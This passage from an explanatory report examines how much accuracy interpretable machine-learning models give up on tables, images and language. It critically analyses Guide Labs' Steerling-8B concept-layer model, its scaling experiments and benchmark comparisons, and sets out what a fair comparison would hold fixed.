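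The tuning makes this good evidence, since a carefully tuned model can easily beat one left on its default settings. The result rules out the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but a hospital could still find that an interpretable model is slightly less accurate on its own data. In the earlier comparison, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower, so the black box correctly ranked 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of cases. Whether that difference matters depends on how much harm a wrong ranking does.

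The black boxes have also improved. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a summary of benchmark results, describes TabPFN v2, a transformer trained on about 100 million synthetic datasets and published in 2025. On tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it reportedly took 2.8 seconds to beat every baseline, including ensembles tuned for four hours. Kruschel and colleagues finished their comparison before this model appeared. If its advantage holds up, additive models now have a more accurate black box to match on small tables, which are common in medicine.

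The loss in accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tables. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best on tasks that required predicting a number. Anyone who compares a black box with a single decision tree on such a task may therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

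Billa and colleagues also found that methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For a small table, this may mean a longer wait for a model that then runs for years, so many users should be happy to accept that.

### Images

A fair test on images compares the same underlying network, or backbone, with and without the interpretable parts. Chen and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet, their bird classifier, and reported that adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The prototypes make the network only partly interpretable. The loss in accuracy is small for a bird guide but possibly serious for a cancer screen.

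A small loss of accuracy can be a warning sign. L2X, which encoded the answer in the position of a single pixel, lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on handwritten digits, while REAL-X, whose training discourages such encoding, lost 4. An accuracy figure for a model like L2X, or for a concept model that may leak information, means little unless the developer has also checked that the explanation contains what the prediction depends on.

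Accuracy tables don't show every drawback of interpretable models. For example, Bhalla and colleagues tried a B-cos network on chest X-rays, and it failed to converge. Their own method, DiET, hardly changes the original network's predictions, but it produces a black box with testable attributions, which is much less than Rudin asks for.

### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious test in language modeling is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Guide Labs, which produced all the figures below, claims that making the model interpretable reduced its accuracy only slightly.

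An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$, and a final layer turns $h$ into a score for each possible next token. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits $h$ into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of directions for another 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the rest of $h$.

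The remainder makes this constraint looser than it sounds. Since $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$, the three parts add up to $h$, so in normal use the final layer receives the same input it would without the concept layer. Guide Labs applies the constraint during training, by penalising the model for predicting the wrong concepts and by randomly switching off the remainder so that the model can't depend on it too much.

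After the main phases of training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the contributions to the output. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't mean that a person could name 87.6% of what went into a prediction. It is also based on absolute values, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel. If the named concepts contribute +3, the unnamed ones −3 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 6/7, or about 86%, even though their net contribution is zero.

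Steerling-8B's other departure from standard practice is masking. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens replaced by a special marker, while most language models learn to predict the next token from those before it. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block's tokens in any order. Training with the marker makes removal tests fair, but it may affect accuracy separately from the concept layer.

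To measure how concepts affect accuracy, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For each of several computing budgets, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the larger ones less text, and found the lowest loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text. To make the comparison fair, they counted the concept layer's computation against the budget. They then fitted a curve $L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha}$ to the lowest loss at each budget $C$. The table shows the fitted exponents and what they imply.

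| Family | Exponent $\alpha$ | Fall in loss when compute rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

The exponents show that models with concepts improve faster than ordinary ones. This doesn't fit Guide Labs's conclusion that concepts impose a small, fixed offset for each type of model rather than a growing penalty, because a fixed offset would require parallel curves. Taken literally, the exponents imply that models with concepts would eventually overtake ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. Guide Labs offers a better explanation: every model uses the same concept library, so the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer therefore harms performance less as models grow, for reasons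 unrelated to whether concepts and accuracy are compatible.

The experiments showed no growing penalty in the range tested. Guide Labs describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets run from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3.1\times10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$. Steerling-8B took $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, nearly 250 times the largest budget in the experiments.

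Guide Labs also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. The predicted loss was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, which means that the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than expected. This is a respectable forecast given how much larger Steerling-8B is. But it compares one interpretable model with others, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

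### How Steerling-8B compares with its peers

Guide Labs compares its full-sized model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' open models and reports that it performs within about 10% of peers that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks and shows two of them separately, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems).

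| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B scores 11% below the peer average of 57.8 and 23% below OLMo 2, the best peer. These percentages understate the gap because they include points that guessing would earn. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing scores 25. Steerling-8B scores 21 points above that, while LLaMA 3 scores 40 points above it.

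The gap widened after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, this version averaged 33.6, which is 26% below the 45.4 average of the five peers in that comparison.

These comparisons don't isolate the accuracy lost to interpretability, and they could overstate or understate it. Steerling-8B had less compute than its peers, and Guide Labs admits to mistakes that had little to do with concepts, including too little maths and code in the training data. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with a better data mixture and other changes, raised its GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4. However, the two peers it beats date from 2023, and Steerling-8B learned mostly from a newer web collection that had been filtered for quality, so better data could be hiding a real loss. LLaDA, the most similar in design because it is also a diffusion model, scored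 10 points higher with more compute.

All of these models are small and far behind the frontier systems of 2026. Steerling-8B scored 8.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems that frontier models solve almost completely. It may be useful to someone who needs concept attributions, but we can't infer from it how much accuracy a frontier model would lose by providing them.

### Trade-offs within one model

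Comparing two finished models shows only one trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A developer who can adjust how interpretable a model is would rather see how accuracy changes across the range. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes generating a set of models for a tabular dataset, each with a different balance of the two, and letting the user choose.

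For some models the penalty itself limits the loss. CORELS, the rule-list algorithm from an earlier section, adds a charge of $\lambda$ per rule to the training error and picks the list with the lowest total. If that list has $r$ rules and error $e$, any other list with $r'$ rules and error $e'$ must satisfy

$$e-e'\le\lambda\,(r'-r).$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, a list with five more rules can be at most 5 percentage points more accurate on the training data. Halving $\lambda$ halves that bound. A court can use the bound to see how much training accuracy it gives up, at most, by keeping the list short, but not how much better a neural network would be.

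Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured training error and the Rashomon ratio as they made decision trees deeper and polynomials more complex. At first, the error fell while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. Beyond a certain point, the error barely changed and the ratio fell, because the class kept growing without gaining better models. They found this pattern on all 52 datasets they tried. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity, since simpler models were less accurate and more complex ones were barely better.

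Choosing features that people understand can also make a model easier to understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had people rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and one about detecting smokers from medical measurements. They selected the ten most useful features, kept the five that people understood best, and compared the resulting model with one that used the five most useful. They report that classification performance stayed high. This was a proof of concept and the raters were not the intended users, but it suggests that some features are similar enough in usefulness that designers can choose the ones people understand better.

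In language models, the amount of masking is a setting of this kind, and Steerling-8B's training shows that too much of it can lower accuracy. Guide Labs gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. MMLU scores peaked about halfway through, when the share was near 50%, and then fell by roughly a quarter. Guide Labs suspected that the masking caused the drop and tested this by training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion more tokens, once with masking rates spread evenly and once with heavy masking.

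| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29.8 | 14.0 | 32.1 |
| Even spread of masking rates | 41.6 | 32.8 | 37.6 |
| Masking around 80% | 28.0 | 35.5 | 35.9 |

Heavy masking lowered accuracy on MMLU by almost 14 points but slightly raised it on GSM8K. The MMLU drop did not appear in the small experiments before the main run, where the schedule that later failed even did slightly better. A loss of accuracy that is absent when a model with 1.5 billion parameters is trained briefly may therefore appear in a longer run, which is also a reason for caution about the extrapolated offset.

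Moderate masking seems cheap, since the retraining methods of Hase and colleagues and of Madsen and colleagues cost little or no ordinary accuracy.

The other important setting is how much of the prediction has to pass through the explained parts. Removing Steerling-8B's remainder would raise the concepts' share to 100%, but Guide Labs kept it because removing it hurt capability too much in a small-scale test. This is the project's clearest sign of a trade-off. Guide Labs later switched off the remainder during training 30% of the time instead of 10%, and the concepts' share rose from 85.1% to 87.6%. Benchmark scores also improved, but the data and the masking changed at the same time, so we can't tell whether switching off the remainder more often hurt performance.

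Guide Labs ran a cleaner, paired experiment, repeating a 10-billion-token run with added phases that taught the model to respond when someone strengthens a concept. The average score across five benchmarks went from 52.0 to 51.9, and the model got better at expressing the chosen concept in fluent text. Making concepts more controllable therefore barely reduced accuracy in that run, although the model already had its concept layer and had presumably already lost accuracy because of it.

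### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

For a fair comparison, both models need the same training data, computing budget and care in tuning, as well as the same backbone for images and text. Otherwise a better dataset or a longer hyperparameter search can easily affect accuracy more than interpretability does. Both models should also be strong examples of their kind. The black box should be the strongest available for the task, which for small tables may now mean a model like TabPFN v2. The interpretable model should be an explainable boosting machine where that suits the data, rather than a token decision tree.

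Holding the amount of interpretability fixed is harder. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. Rossberg and colleagues report a view that the trade-off is rarely observed largely because nobody measures interpretability objectively. A developer can still set a requirement in advance, for example that the explanation has at most ten rules, or that radiologists can't recover the hospital from the concept scores, and then compare the accuracy of models that meet it. Without such a requirement, a leaky concept model will appear to provide interpretability with little loss of accuracy.

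The test set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real loss of accuracy from chance. With 1,000 patients and two models that are each about 90% accurate, chance can produce a difference of up to about 2.6 percentage points if the models' errors are unrelated, and many of the disputed losses are smaller than that. Testing both models on the same patients reduces the difference due to chance if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

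Steerling-8B lacks a comparison with a twin that Guide Labs trains on the same text with the same masking but no concept layer. The main training run took about 161,000 hours of processor time, so training a full-sized twin would be expensive. Guide Labs could learn a lot for less money by training pairs of models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. It would train each pair several times, for much longer than in the scaling experiments, and report the gap in loss and benchmark scores at every training budget. Adding a third model that predicts the next token would separate the accuracy lost to masking from the accuracy lost to concepts. A gap between the twins that stayed constant as the budget grew would directly support the claim of a fixed offset.
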